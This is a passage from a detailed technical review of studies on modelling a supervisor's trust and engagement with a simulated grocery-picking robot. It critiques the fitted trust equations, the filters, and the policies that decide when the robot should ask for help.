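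The policy's behaviour also depends on those estimates. The robot starts with b = 0.82 and attempts the first hard trial. If it fails, the belief falls to 0.82 × 0.67 + 0.18 × 0.12 = 0.57, so the robot asks for help in the next hard trial. Each request closes 13% of the gap between the belief and 1, raising the belief to 0.63, 0.68, 0.72 and then 0.75. Successes in easy trials don't change the belief, so the robot makes its next hard attempt after four requests. If the true effect of a request were 0.30, one standard error higher, two requests would be enough. If it were zero, within one standard error in the other direction, a robot with the same threshold would ask for help in every hard trial for the rest of the session.

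The two papers' formula for updating the belief has another weakness. It adjusts the belief according to the outcome of the trial, but omits the step in which a filter corrects its estimate using the supervisor's decision. It therefore makes little use of interruptions, which are the clearest sign of low trust that the robot gets. An interruption in the first hard trial lowers the belief from 0.82 to 0.57, exactly as a failure does, but including the evidence from the interruption itself would lower it to 0.30.

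### Testing the policy on new supervisors

Mangalindan and colleagues recruited 20 new participants to compare this trust-aware policy with one that ignored trust. Each person did one block of 20 easy and 20 hard trials with each policy. Half started with the trust-aware robot and half with the other. The researchers excluded two people for the same reasons as before, which left 18.

The comparison robot used only the average interruption rate. Participants in the first experiment interrupted 18.5% of hard attempts and relied on the robot in the other 81.5%. A hard attempt was therefore worth 1.25 × 0.815 = 1.02 points, slightly more than the 1 point for asking for help, so the robot never asked. If participants had interrupted just over 20% of hard attempts, it would have asked for help in every hard trial.

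The median score was 84 with the trust-aware policy and 69 without it (p = 0.0007). The trust-aware robot collected more objects on its own, even though it handed some hard trials to the supervisor, and participants interrupted it fewer times. Every participant worked with both robots, so differences between participants in skill or general suspicion of robots can't explain the result.

The 15-point gain is larger than the model can explain. With the success rates of the first experiment, the model predicts about 76 points per block for the robot that never asks. No policy could average more than 81, which is what the robot would earn if it attempted everything and the supervisor never interrupted, so the largest gain the model allows is about 5 points. If supervisors interrupted the comparison robot more often than the first group had, that would explain its low score but not the other robot's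 median of 84. A median that high would require good luck, or supervisors who could tell which attempts were about to fail, which the model assumes they cannot do.

The test also does not isolate the benefit of estimating trust, because the comparison robot never asked for help. The trust-aware robot may have scored higher because it asked at all, because it chose when to ask, or both. A third robot that asked in a fixed share of hard trials, whatever the supervisor did, would have separated the two effects. The pilot gives weak evidence that choosing when to ask helps. Its comparison robot asked in every hard trial and had a median score of 51, against 57 for the trust-aware policy, but only five people took part. In another small experiment, with six participants whose pay depended on the team's performance, the trust-aware policy again scored higher than the robot that never asked.

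Before the experiment and after each block, participants also answered 14 items from a standard trust questionnaire, estimating what percentage of the time the robot would be dependable, have errors, and so on. With the negative items reversed, the average was 64.6 before the experiment, 66.4 after the comparison robot and 72.1 after the trust-aware one. The difference between the two robots is statistically significant (p = 0.034), but the increase from the start to the trust-aware robot is just short of significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.055).

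Some of this difference may come from participants describing the robots accurately rather than trusting one more. The trust-aware robot asked for help with difficult objects, which gave it fewer chances to fail, and participants gave it a lower figure for errors, 21% against 29%. The biggest difference on any item was for "communicate with people", at 39% against 28%, and the trust-aware robot did communicate more. Its trust ratings during the blocks were also higher, averaging 7.7 out of 10 against 6.7. Participants interrupted it less, but rated their reliance on the two robots almost equally, at 7.6 and 7.7, perhaps because they didn't count answering a request for help as relying on the robot. The higher trust ratings are an improvement only if the robot deserves them.

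### Whether the hidden state is trust

Calling one level of a hidden state "high trust" does not make it trust. Mangalindan and colleagues therefore compared the model's estimates with what participants in the first experiment said. Each time the robot finished a shelf, participants rated their trust from 0 to 10. The median probability of high trust rose with the rating, along an S-shaped curve:

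probability of high trust = 0.885 / (1 + e^(−1.184 × (rating − 2.932)))

The paper describes the model's estimates and the ratings as isomorphic, meaning that they have the same structure. Their agreement is some evidence for the model, since the ratings played no part in fitting it, but "isomorphic" is too strong. The curve gives 0.46 at a rating of 3, 0.81 at 5, and 0.88 at both 7 and 10. The model can therefore separate doubtful supervisors from the rest, but it hardly distinguishes someone who is neutral from someone who trusts the robot completely. No participant gave a rating below 3, so there are no data to support the bottom of the curve. The threshold of 0.73 corresponds to a rating of just over 4, slightly below neutral, which is at least a sensible point for the robot to start asking for help.

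The agreement could also arise without the model measuring trust. Failures lower the model's estimate and successes on hard tasks raise it, and people's ratings probably respond to the same events. A running count of recent failures might follow the ratings equally well. The paper does not compare the model with such a count, which would show how much the hidden state adds.

In the pilot, Mangalindan and colleagues define the hidden state as how well the supervisor expects the robot to perform. In Lee and See's scheme, this is a belief that helps shape trust, while trust itself is an attitude. The model also omits self-confidence. Supervisors may interrupt a robot they trust because they handle the joystick well, or rely on one they doubt because they find the joystick awkward. Lee and Moray found in the pasteurisation plant that operators' choices depended on trust relative to self-confidence,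 and a model fitted only to reliance and interruption would combine the two in a single state. Collecting ratings of joystick skill along with the trust ratings after each shelf would have helped to separate them.

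## The same robot supervised alongside a tracking task: the linear model

In the single-task experiments, supervisors only watched and helped the robot. Mangalindan and Srivastava kept the simulated robot and the grocery shelves but gave supervisors a second task, and modelled trust and engagement as separate states.

### Two tasks on two screens

Participants watched the robot on one screen and, on the screen next to it, used a mouse to keep the cursor inside a moving ball. A tracking trial ended once the cursor had spent a total of 5 seconds inside the ball, and the score was 5 seconds divided by the length of the trial, as a percentage. Participants had to aim for at least 75%, which meant finishing within 6.7 seconds, with the cursor outside the ball for no more than 1.7 seconds. The ball moved at either a slow or a normal speed.

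Eleven first- and second-year students took part, none of them in engineering. Each completed 30 easy and 30 hard trials in random order, half with the slow ball and half with the normal one. The robot succeeded in 96% of its easy attempts and 75% of its hard ones. It asked for help at random, in 10% of easy trials and 30% of hard ones. After every trial, participants rated their trust in the robot on an 11-point scale.

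The robot's task was scored as in the larger single-task study, including 3 points for a successful attempt and a loss of 4 for a failure. Reaching 75% in the tracking task added only 0.25 points with the slow ball and 0.5 with the normal one. Participants reached 75% in 78% of normal-speed trials, so leaving the robot alone was worth about 0.39 extra points. This lowers the success probability below which an interruption makes sense from 57% to about 52%. A supervisor who cared only about points would have behaved almost exactly as in the single-task study, and should still never have interrupted a robot that succeeds three times out of four.

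### Average ratings and scores

Average trust ratings after each kind of event were:

| What happened | Easy trials | Hard trials | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 7.38 | 7.36 | 7.37 |
| Request for help | 7.30 | 6.98 | 7.03 |
| Failure | 6.36 | 6.68 | 6.60 |
| Interruption | 5.00 | 6.29 | 6.17 |

Trust ratings were lowest after interruptions, but supervisors who interrupted probably trusted the robot less to begin with. The averages combine that earlier distrust with any loss of trust caused by the interruption, so they don't establish that interrupting damages trust more than a failure does. Separating the two requires a model that accounts for trust before the event.

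Mangalindan and Srivastava do not give the number of interruptions, but it can be narrowed down from the average ratings if these pool all participants. Ratings are whole numbers, so only certain counts produce averages of 6.29, 5.00 and 6.17. The smallest are 21 interruptions in hard trials and 2 in easy ones, and the next smallest are 38 and 4. The experiment had about 231 hard attempts, and 21 interruptions would be 9% of them, close to the reported interruption rate of 0.095. The experiment therefore probably contained only about two dozen interruptions, so anything the model infers from them rests on little data.

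Tracking scores averaged 89% with the slow ball and 82% with the normal-speed ball. Participants reached a score of 75% in 90% of slow trials and 78% of normal-speed trials. They never reached 75% in trials where they interrupted the robot.

### Estimating the trust equation

The trust model is the linear dynamical system introduced at the start, with a separate push for each of seven events:

next trust = 0.92 × present trust + push for the event + process noise

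rating = 1.00 × trust + measurement noise

Both kinds of noise have an estimated variance of 0.22, or a standard deviation of 0.47 points.

Trust is observed only through noisy ratings, so ordinary regression of next trust on present trust and the event can't estimate these numbers directly. Mangalindan and Srivastava instead use expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the hidden states and re-estimating the coefficients. The Baum-Welch algorithm in the single-task study is the version for discrete levels. In the expectation step, a Kalman filter runs forwards through the ratings and a second pass runs backwards, so the estimate of trust at each trial draws on the ratings before and after it. If the robot did nothing unusual and someone's ratings are 7, 7, 5, 7, 7, the 5 looks mostly like noise, whereas in 7, 7, 5, 5, 5 it looks like a real fall in trust. In the maximisation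 step, the algorithm fits the regression to these estimates, allowing for their uncertainty, and updates the noise variances from the residuals.

The persistence coefficient of 0.92 gives a half-life of ln 0.5 / ln 0.92, or about 8.3 trials. Dividing each push by 1 − 0.92 = 0.08 gives the resting levels:

| Event | Push | Resting level | Next trust, starting from 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy success | 0.76 | 9.5 | 7.20 |
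| Hard success | 0.78 | 9.75 | 7.22 |
| Easy request for help | 0.26 | 3.25 | 6.70 |
| Hard request for help | 0.52 | 6.5 | 6.96 |
| Easy failure | −0.38 | −4.75 | 6.06 |
| Hard failure | −0.43 | −5.4 | 6.01 |
| Interruption | −0.12 | −1.5 | 6.32 |

With the experiment's mix of events, the average push is about 0.56, so trust settles around 0.56 / 0.08 = 7.0. This agrees well with the ratings and makes 7 a natural starting point for trust.

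From there, a hard success adds 0.22 points and a hard failure subtracts 0.99. It takes about four hard successes in a row to make up for one hard failure, bringing trust to 6.31, 6.58, 6.84 and then 7.07. The negative resting levels lie off the rating scale, and eleven hard failures in a row would take trust from 7 to below 0.

The model also separates the effect of an interruption from the low trust that precedes it, which comparing averages does not. Ratings are lower after interruptions than after failures, but an interruption lowers trust less from the same starting level. When trust is at 7, an interruption lowers it by 0.68 points and a failure by nearly a whole point. This difference is relevant to the single-task model, which treated interruptions and failures as the same bad experience.

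However, in the single-task model easy successes did nothing to restore low trust, while in the linear model an easy success raises trust almost as much as a hard one. This may be because the single-task model inferred trust from interruptions, nearly all of which happened in hard trials, while the linear model uses ratings. A supervisor might rate the robot more highly after watching it pick up an easy object and still be ready to stop it at the next obstacle.

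By the model's estimates, what the robot and supervisor did accounts for only about 40% of the disturbance to trust from one trial to the next. The shifts in trust caused by events in this experiment have a variance of about 0.14, compared with 0.22 for the process noise. A single success moves trust by less than half a standard deviation of the noise. Only failures have an effect large enough that it would stand out in one person's ratings.

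The pushes for failures are uncertain. Because the robot failed at random, supervisors who saw a hard failure should have had the same average trust beforehand as those who saw a hard success. Their average ratings afterwards should then differ by about as much as the two pushes do, which is 1.21 points, but they differ by only 0.68. The agreement is better for easy trials, where the pushes differ by 1.14 and the average ratings by 1.02. There were only about 50 hard failures, so chance could explain the discrepancy, and the equation has the advantage of comparing each rating with the same person's earlier ones. But if the averages are closer to the truth, a hard failure lowers trust from 7 to about 6.5, and two successes are enough to restore it. The paper gives no standard errors for its coefficients, so readers cannot directly tell how far off each estimate might be.

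### One memory for eleven people

The persistence coefficient may be too high, because Mangalindan and Srivastava report a single set of coefficients for all participants. Suppose one person usually rates the robot 9 and another usually rates it 5, whatever the robot does. An equation with one resting level near 7 for both would predict that their ratings converge. With a persistence of 0.57, the value that Lee and Moray found in the pasteurisation plant, the first person's predicted trust would fall from 9 to 8.1, then 7.6, then 7.4. Because the actual ratings would stay near 9 and 5, fitting the equation would push the persistence towards 1, which keeps the two predictions apart for longer. Lasting differences between people could inflate the persistence estimate in the single-task model in a similar way.

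Giving each participant their own resting level would show how much of the 0.92 reflects memory. Williams and colleagues went further in a study of 51 people, fitting separate models to individuals, to three clusters of similar people and to all 51 together. Some people responded about equally to good and bad performance and others did not, which a single set of coefficients would hide.

### Whether requests for help raise trust

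Mangalindan and Srivastava conclude from the positive pushes of 0.26 and 0.52 that asking for help can repair and increase trust. This repeats the mistake, described earlier, of reading the sign of a push as the direction in which trust moves. A request raises trust only if trust is below 6.5 in a hard trial or 3.25 in an easy one. Trust was usually at 7, where a request lowers it by 0.04 points in a hard trial and 0.30 in an easy one. The reduction of 0.04 is too small to distinguish from no change, because rounding alone could put the resting level for hard trials anywhere between about 6.1 and 7.0. Dividing by 0.08 magnifies any error in the persistence coefficient.

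Their conclusion does hold for doubtful supervisors. At a trust of 4, a hard request raises trust to 4.20, though even then a hard success would raise it more, to 4.46.

A fairer question for a robot facing a hard object is whether asking leaves trust higher than trying would. An attempt can end in success, failure or an interruption. If the supervisor relies on the robot with probability 0.89, the average push from an attempt is

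0.89 × (0.75 × 0.78 − 0.25 × 0.43) − 0.11 × 0.12 = 0.41

which is less than the 0.52 for a request. On these estimates, asking leaves trust about 0.11 points higher on average, because it avoids the risk of a failure. In easy trials, where failures are rare, an attempt has an average push of about 0.71 and asking leaves trust 0.45 points lower.

The experiment also allows a simpler test that doesn't depend on the equation. The robot decided at random whether to ask or try, so any systematic difference between the ratings that followed must be an effect of that decision. In hard trials, the average rating was 6.98 after requests and about 7.1 after attempts, including those that supervisors interrupted. In easy trials, both averages were about 7.3. These comparisons don't show that asking raises trust, nor do they support the 0.45-point penalty for asking in easy trials. The differences are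 small enough to be chance, and the choice between asking and trying most likely made little difference to trust on average.

### Engagement has almost no memory

The engagement equation has the same form:

next engagement = 0.19 × present engagement + push for the event + process noise

tracking score = 9.96 × engagement + measurement noise

Engagement runs from 0 to 10, so it is roughly the tracking score divided by ten. A change in engagement has a half-life of ln 0.5 / ln 0.19, or about 0.4 of a trial. After a 4-point drop, only 0.76 points of the drop remain one trial later, and 0.14 after two. A supervisor's engagement therefore depends almost entirely on the present trial, whereas their trust reflects what the robot did over the last dozen trials or more.

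There are eight pushes, one for each combination of the ball's speed, the robot's current action and the supervisor's previous experience with the robot. Mangalindan and Srivastava count the previous trial as a good experience if the robot succeeded or asked for help, and as a bad one if it failed or the supervisor interrupted it.

| Robot's present action | Previous experience | Push, slow ball | Push, normal ball |
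|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for help | Good | 7.47 | 6.72 |
| Asks for help | Bad | 7.24 | 6.38 |
| Attempts the task | Good | 7.30 | 6.51 |
| Attempts the task | Bad | 7.06 | 6.59 |

Dividing by 1 − 0.19 = 0.81 gives resting levels from 7.9 to 9.2. Multiplying these by 9.96 gives tracking scores between 78% and 92%.

Mangalindan and Srivastava draw three conclusions. The first is that pushes are higher with the slow ball, which is true in all four rows. The second is that they are usually higher when the robot asks for help. A robot that has asked will wait, so the supervisor can finish tracking before picking up the joystick, whereas a robot making an attempt needs watching. Three of the four comparisons fit this second conclusion, and the exception is the normal ball after a bad experience, where the push is 6.38 if the robot asks and 6.59 if it attempts the task.

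Their third conclusion is that a bad experience lowers engagement in the next trial, because supervisors who have just seen a failure watch the robot more closely. They state no exception, but there is one when the ball is normal and the robot makes an attempt. The push is then slightly higher after a bad experience (6.59) than after a good one (6.51). This fits awkwardly with their explanation, since a wary supervisor would want to watch the robot particularly when it is making an attempt.

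All four differences, including the exception, are too small to show whether the explanation is right. The process noise in engagement has a standard deviation of 1.2, equivalent to 12 percentage points of tracking score. Only about 35 trials in the experiment combined a normal ball, an attempt and a bad previous experience, so the estimated push for that combination could easily be off by 0.2. Each estimated push for a request after a bad experience is based on about nine trials and could be off by 0.4. The differences that Mangalindan and Srivastava attribute to bad experiences are between 0.23 and 0.34. Of the three conclusions, only the effect of the ball's speed is secure.

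The measurement noise, by contrast, has a standard deviation of only about 2 percentage points. Because nearly all the random variation in the model is in engagement itself, a filter would move its engagement estimate about 97% of the way towards each new tracking score. It would move its trust estimate about 60% of the way towards each new rating. Engagement in this model is therefore little more than the latest tracking score, so anything that affects the score, including the speed of the ball, also affects engagement.

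### Predicting reliance from trust and engagement

The third part of the model gives the probability that a supervisor relies on the robot when it makes an attempt. It is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1:

probability of reliance = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

easy trials: z = 0.09 × trust + 0.08 × engagement + 3.6

hard trials: z = 0.20 × trust + 0.40 × engagement − 2.7

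Trust here is the supervisor's trust at the start of the trial, and engagement is their engagement in the previous one. Some typical and extreme values give:

| Trust | Engagement | Reliance, easy trial | Reliance, hard trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.5 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.38 |

Supervisors leave the robot alone in easy trials whatever their state of mind. In hard trials, a point of engagement has twice the weight of a point of trust. But the estimated equations imply that trust varies more, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points compared with 1.3 for engagement, so a typical change in engagement has about 1.7 times the effect of a typical change in trust.

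Ordinary changes in trust have little effect on reliance. With engagement at 8.5, the probability of reliance in a hard trial rises from 0.85 at a trust of 5 to 0.92 at a trust of 9. If a supervisor with a trust of 7 sees the robot fail a hard trial instead of succeeding, their probability of relying on it in the next hard trial is 0.87 instead of 0.90. On these estimates, how well a supervisor has just tracked the ball is a better predictor of whether they will interrupt than how the robot has just performed.

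The coefficients rest on very few interruptions, 21 in hard trials and two in easy trials if those counts are right. Two interruptions are enough to show that interruptions are rare in easy trials, but too few to show how trust or engagement affects them, so the weights of 0.09 and 0.08 mean very little. Even in hard trials, one participant who interrupted often and happened to be poor at tracking could strongly affect the weight for engagement.

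### Low engagement as a result of interrupting

Mangalindan and Srivastava suggest that absorbed supervisors interrupt less because they are concentrating on the ball rather than the robot. This is plausible, but interrupting also lowers the tracking score. Participants steered the robot's arm with a joystick and the cursor with a mouse, and had only 1.7 seconds to spare away from the ball. Someone who spends 5 seconds on the ball and 10 seconds on the robot scores 33%, however absorbed they were before the robot got into difficulty.

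An interruption ruins the tracking score for that trial, so pairing each decision with the score from the same trial would by itself make low engagement appear to predict interruptions. Using the previous trial's engagement avoids the simplest form of this problem but does not remove it entirely. A low previous score partly identifies people who have just interrupted, and they may be more likely to interrupt again for reasons other than low engagement.

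To illustrate how large this effect could be, suppose that 3 of the 11 participants interrupt 25% of hard attempts, the other 8 interrupt 4%, and engagement affects no one. The overall rate is then just under 10%. A participant who interrupted the previous trial has a 70% chance of being one of the three frequent interrupters. Their chance of interrupting the next hard attempt is therefore 0.70 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.04, or about 19%, compared with about 9% after any other trial. In the fitted model, the chance of an interruption rises from 11% to 25% when engagement falls from 8.5 to 6 and trust stays at 7. Differences between people could therefore produce much of the apparent effect of engagement. Including trust in the model removes some of this bias, since frequent interrupters probably give lower ratings, but only as far as the ratings capture what makes them interrupt.

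Scores fell below 75% in about 105 of the 660 trials, and probably fewer than a quarter of those trials had interruptions, so most low scores had other causes. But the interrupted trials probably include the lowest scores, which have the most influence on the estimated weight. Refitting the model without the trials that follow an interruption would show how much of the 0.40 remains.

A faster ball is harder to follow, which lowers the score, but it may demand more attention. The model treats the lower score as lower engagement and predicts that supervisors are about three percentage points more likely to interrupt the next hard attempt. If the faster ball keeps their eyes off the robot, this prediction is in the wrong direction.

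Mangalindan and Srivastava also propose that engagement could serve as a measure of trust, reasoning that supervisors who distrust the robot watch it closely and neglect the ball. Their experiment recorded a trust rating and a tracking score in every trial, so they could have tested this, but they do not report the correlation. However, *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust* (Sato, 2020) describes earlier findings that people with a heavier tracking load looked at an automated system less often and also trusted it less. This suggests that a supervisor who is engrossed in the ball does not necessarily trust the robot.

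### Interruption rates with and without the second task

If a second task draws attention away from the robot, supervisors should interrupt less often than those in the single-task studies. Mangalindan and Srivastava report a lower interruption rate, 0.095 compared with 0.173 in the earlier pilot, and suggest divided engagement as a possible reason. They do not say what the rates are fractions of, and knowing this could reverse the comparison.

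In *When To Seek Help*, the larger single-task study, supervisors interrupted 18.5% of hard attempts and 0.6% of easy ones. This is only about 7% of all attempts, because easy attempts outnumbered hard ones. If 0.095 were also a rate over all attempts, supervisors with a second task would have interrupted more often than those without one.

It is more likely that both of the reported rates are for hard attempts only. In the pilot by Mangalindan and colleagues, a rate of 17.3% over all attempts would mean about 85 interruptions. Nearly all of them would have to fall among some 160 hard attempts, so participants would have interrupted about half of those. The pilot's model gives an interruption probability that high only when trust is low, and has every participant starting with high trust. In the dual-task experiment, 9.5% of all attempts would be about 50 interruptions, and no number between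 48 and 52 can produce the average ratings after interruptions. The reliance model also fits the narrower definition, since it puts the chance of interrupting a typical hard attempt at 11%. On that basis, the three studies compare as follows:

| Study | Participants | Robot's success rate, hard attempts | Interruptions per hard attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single task, pilot | 9 | 0.83 | 0.173 |
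| Single task, larger study | 33 | 0.75 | 0.185 |
| With tracking task | 11 | 0.75 | 0.095 |

The larger study is the better comparison because its robot had the same success rate in hard trials and earned the same points. Interruptions were about half as common with the tracking task, a difference of nine percentage points. Decisions by the same person are not independent, and the pilot's participants differed widely in how readily they interrupted. If people's individual rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the standard error of the difference between groups of 11 and 33 is at least 5 points, so the difference is not clearly distinguishable from chance. Treating every decision as independent would put the difference at more than three times its standard error.

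The groups also differed in ways unrelated to the second task. Mangalindan and colleagues excluded inattentive participants from the larger study, while the dual-task paper mentions no exclusions. Inattentive participants would probably interrupt less, so any who remained in the dual-task study would lower its interruption rate. Rating trust after every trial, not just after every shelf, may also have changed how participants thought about the robot.

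Even a real reduction would not prove that supervisors failed to notice the robot's difficulties. They may have noticed but decided that stopping it was not worth losing the ball, although they had little reason to decide this when so few tracking points were at stake. Their trust may also have changed. *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports that people entrusted more to a robot after a mentally demanding shared task than after an easy one.

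The dual-task experiment could have provided a cleaner test, because every participant tracked the ball at both speeds in a random order. If the harder tracking task keeps supervisors from intervening, each person should interrupt the robot less often at the normal speed than at the slow one. Mangalindan and Srivastava estimated reliance separately for the two speeds when designing a comparison robot for their next experiment, but the paper does not report these estimates.

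## A robot that decides when to ask for help from estimated trust and engagement

Mangalindan and Srivastava fitted the dual-task model so that a robot could use it. In their second experiment, the robot estimated its supervisor's trust and engagement as it worked, and used the estimates to decide whether to attempt each object or ask for help. It based the estimates on the supervisor's tracking scores and decisions to rely on or interrupt it, without any trust ratings.

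### Estimating trust from choices

A Kalman filter cannot use the supervisor's decisions to rely on the robot or interrupt it, because the filter corrects its estimate in proportion to the gap between the predicted and actual measurements. A trust rating can be 1.2 points below the prediction, but an interruption has no numerical value to compare. It has only a probability, which depends on trust through an S-shaped curve. Multiplying a bell-shaped distribution of possible trust levels by that curve gives a lopsided distribution, which a mean and a variance no longer fully describe.

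A particle filter does not need the spread to have any particular shape. Each of its guesses, called particles, pairs a level of trust with a level of engagement. Suppose there are only two particles, both with an engagement of 8.5. One has a trust of 8 and the other 5, and they start with equal weight, so the average trust is 6.5. The robot attempts a hard object and the supervisor interrupts. The fitted reliance curve gives an interruption a probability of 0.09 at a trust of 8 and 0.15 at a trust of 5, so the weights become 37% and 63%, and the average trust falls to 6.1.

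Next, the filter uses the trust equation to update the particles to 0.92 × 8 − 0.12 = 7.24 and 0.92 × 5 − 0.12 = 4.48. The weighted average is now 5.5. The filter then adds a different random disturbance to each particle. It updates engagement in the same way, and particles whose engagement fits the tracking score gain weight. Particle filters usually then copy the particles with high weights and drop those with low weights, so that few particles represent unlikely guesses. When the robot asks for help, there is no choice to observe, so only the tracking score changes the weights.

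However, the choices provide little information about trust. If the fitted equations are right, a filter given every event but no ratings or choices has a typical error of √(0.22 / (1 − 0.92²)), or about 1.2 points. A rating after every trial would reduce this to about 0.4. With trust near 7 and engagement near 8.5, the evidence from an interruption in a hard trial lowers the estimate by only about a quarter of a point, and the evidence from reliance raises it by about 0.03. The robot's trust estimate therefore depends mostly on its own recent successes and failures, and would be almost the same for a supervisor who usually rates the robot 5 as for one who usually rates it 9.

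### Planning five trials ahead

Mangalindan and Srivastava used model predictive control to turn the estimates into decisions. This kind of controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again from the resulting state.

At the start of a trial, the robot has information on whether the object is hard, how fast the ball is moving and how the last trial ended. It has none of this information for later trials, so the planner replaces each random event with its average. To predict trust after a trial, the planner multiplies current trust by 0.92 and adds an amount that depends on the robot's action. For an attempt, this amount averages 0.71 in an easy trial and 0.41 in a hard one. Half the trials are hard, so the planner uses 0.56 for a later attempt. If trust is 7, the predicted trust is 0.92 × 7 + 0.56 = 7.0. For a request for help, the amount averages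 0.39, which gives 6.8. The planner predicts engagement similarly, and adds up the expected points from both tasks over five trials.

It then searches for the five choices that give the highest total. Each choice is a probability of making an attempt, anywhere from 0 to 1, so a standard optimisation routine can adjust it gradually. The robot uses the first probability for the current object, discards the other four, updates its estimates after the trial and searches again. Mangalindan and Srivastava treat the number of trials in the plan as a setting to tune, since a longer plan takes more computing and depends more on the model's accuracy.

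Averaging keeps the calculation small, but it estimates the tracking points poorly. Supervisors earn these points only if they score at least 75%, and the planner applies that cut-off to the predicted average score. For example, with a normal-speed ball, a bad previous experience and an engagement of 5.5, the engagement equation predicts a score of 76% if the robot makes an attempt and 74% if it asks for help. The planner therefore counts half a point for the attempt and nothing for the request. But scores vary around the prediction by about 12 percentage points, so the real chances of passing are about 53% and 47%, and the attempt's advantage is only 0.03 points.

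### The policy as a one-step rule

Under the resulting policy, the robot always attempts easy objects. With a hard object, it asks for help whenever engagement is below 5, which corresponds to a tracking score of about 50%. At higher engagement, it asks only if trust is below a threshold, which falls as engagement rises.

A robot that ignored the future would behave in nearly the same way. Leaving the tracking task aside, an attempt at a hard object is worth more than a request when the probability of reliance exceeds 0.80, as in the single-task study. In the fitted reliance curve, this happens when

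0.2 × trust + 0.4 × engagement > 4.09

or, equivalently, when trust is above about 20.4 − 2 × engagement:

| Engagement | Approximate tracking score | Trust needed for an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 10.4 (off the scale) |
| 6 | 60% | 8.4 |
| 7 | 70% | 6.4 |
| 8 | 80% | 4.4 |
| 9 | 90% | 2.4 |

Even a trust rating of 10 is not enough when engagement is below about 5.2. The one-step rule thus reproduces both the cut-off near 5 and the falling threshold.

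Planning ahead therefore adds little. Near the break-even point, trust is about 0.16 points higher after a request than after an attempt, and engagement is usually about 0.2 points higher. Both increases make later interruptions slightly less likely, but the benefit over the next four trials is only one or two hundredths of a point. Including it would raise the trust threshold by at most half a point, which is less than the typical error in the trust estimate.

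The table does not explain why, when the object is hard and the ball moves at normal speed, the trust threshold is lower after a bad experience than after a good one. Mangalindan and Srivastava explain that supervisors are more likely to interrupt after a failure, so the robot asks for help to prevent this. But a lower threshold makes the robot attempt the task at levels of trust where it would otherwise have asked. The tracking points explain the lower threshold better. With the fitted pushes, the planner gives attempts an extra half point after a bad experience when engagement is between about 5 and 6. At an engagement of 5.5, this lowers the one-step threshold from 9.4 to about 0.5. The extra half point depends on the difference between two pushes, 6.59 and 6.38, which is no larger than their likely estimation error.

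The cut-off at an engagement of 5 is also doubtful as a rule about attention. Mangalindan and Srivastava say that a supervisor with low engagement resembles one who has no second task. If so, the reliance curve should roughly predict reliance in the single-task study. At a trust of 7 and an engagement of 0, it predicts that supervisors rely on the robot in 21% of hard attempts, but supervisors in that study relied on it in 81.5%. There are no data that far outside the curve's usual range, and the participants were different people, but the gap is very large. The gap would make more sense if low engagement scores often resulted from interrupting the robot rather than from watching it closely.

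A robot can still use a score that only predicts interruptions. If people who have just interrupted are likely to do so again, it makes sense to ask them for help, whatever the reason. But the policy uses very little of a person's history. Its engagement estimate follows the latest tracking score almost completely, so one easy trial with a good score is enough to erase the sign that the person may interrupt again. The trust estimate reflects more of the earlier trials but changes slowly. If engagement stayed at 8.5, a supervisor with an estimated trust of 7 would have to interrupt about five hard attempts in a row before the robot asked for help because of low trust.

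### How often the robot would ask

Under the fitted equations, engagement rarely falls below 5. After a good experience and an attempt, it averages about 8.1 with the normal ball and 8.9 with the slow one, and its random variation has a standard deviation of about 1.2. A value below 5 should occur in about one trial in 200 with the normal ball and fewer than one in 1,000 with the slow one. The five participants in the evaluation had 75 hard trials in total with this policy, so the rule would most likely never have applied.

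Real scores probably fall that low more often. The equation predicts scores above 100% in about a sixth of slow trials, but tracking scores can't exceed 100%, so the actual variation cannot be bell-shaped and probably has a tail of very low scores. A score below 50% means that a tracking trial lasted more than 10 seconds, which could easily happen when the supervisor left the ball to drive the robot's arm. The low-engagement rule may mostly make the robot ask for help when it encounters a hard object straight after an interruption.

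The model used to design the policy predicts almost no benefit from it. With the trust threshold included, the equations imply that the robot would ask for help in roughly one hard trial in ten, and in most of those trials asking would be worth only about 0.06 points more than trying. Over a block with 15 hard trials, the policy would earn about 0.1 points more than never asking. The advantage rises to perhaps 0.2 points if one also counts the tracking points that supervisors lose when they interrupt, which the planner omits because its engagement equation has no term for an interruption in the current trial.

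### Five supervisors

Mangalindan and Srivastava compared this policy with what they call the greedy policy, which considered only the object's difficulty and the ball's speed. They used the first experiment to estimate how often supervisors relied on the robot and passed the tracking task in each of the four combinations of difficulty and speed. Attempting the object had a higher expected score than asking for help in all four, so the robot never asked for help under the greedy policy.

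Five new participants, three women and two men, completed a block with each robot, in random order. Each block had 15 easy and 15 hard objects, with the slow ball in half of the trials. The results were:

| | Planned policy | Greedy policy |
|---|---|---|
| Median score | 65.75 | 57 |
| Interruptions, all participants | 16 | 23 |

Mangalindan and Srivastava conclude that the planned policy performed better for most participants. They report no significance test, and five people are too few to support much of a conclusion. If the two robots were equally good, there would be a 50% chance that at least three of the five participants scored higher with the planned policy, and a 19% chance that at least four did. One failure in place of a success lowers the score by 7 points, so the 8.75-point difference between the medians is little more than the effect of a single attempt.

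No robot could expect to average more than about 70.8 points, the total if supervisors relied on every attempt and passed every tracking trial: 40.8 from easy objects, 18.75 from hard ones and 11.25 from tracking. Both medians are below this limit, whereas the trust-aware robot's median in the single-task study was above the corresponding limit.

The interruptions can account for only part of the 8.75-point difference. The greedy robot's supervisors interrupted it 4.6 times each on average, and the planned policy's supervisors 3.2 times. Asking for help before the supervisor interrupts gains 1 point, plus at most half a point if the supervisor then passes the tracking trial. Avoiding 1.4 interruptions per person is worth about 2 points, and even a robot that foresaw all 4.6 and asked for help each time would gain less than 7. The rest of the difference probably comes from chance in which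 attempts succeeded. With the observed interruptions, the greedy robot should average about 62 points and the other about 64, and both medians differ from those figures by no more than the effect of one failed attempt.

The number of interruptions is a reason to doubt the model. If nearly all 23 interruptions of the greedy robot were in hard trials, as in the first experiment, supervisors interrupted 31% of hard attempts, while the fitted curve predicts about 11% for a typical supervisor. These five people may simply have been more willing to interrupt, but a robot needs to detect that kind of difference, and a single set of coefficients with so little weight on individual choices is poorly suited to detecting it.

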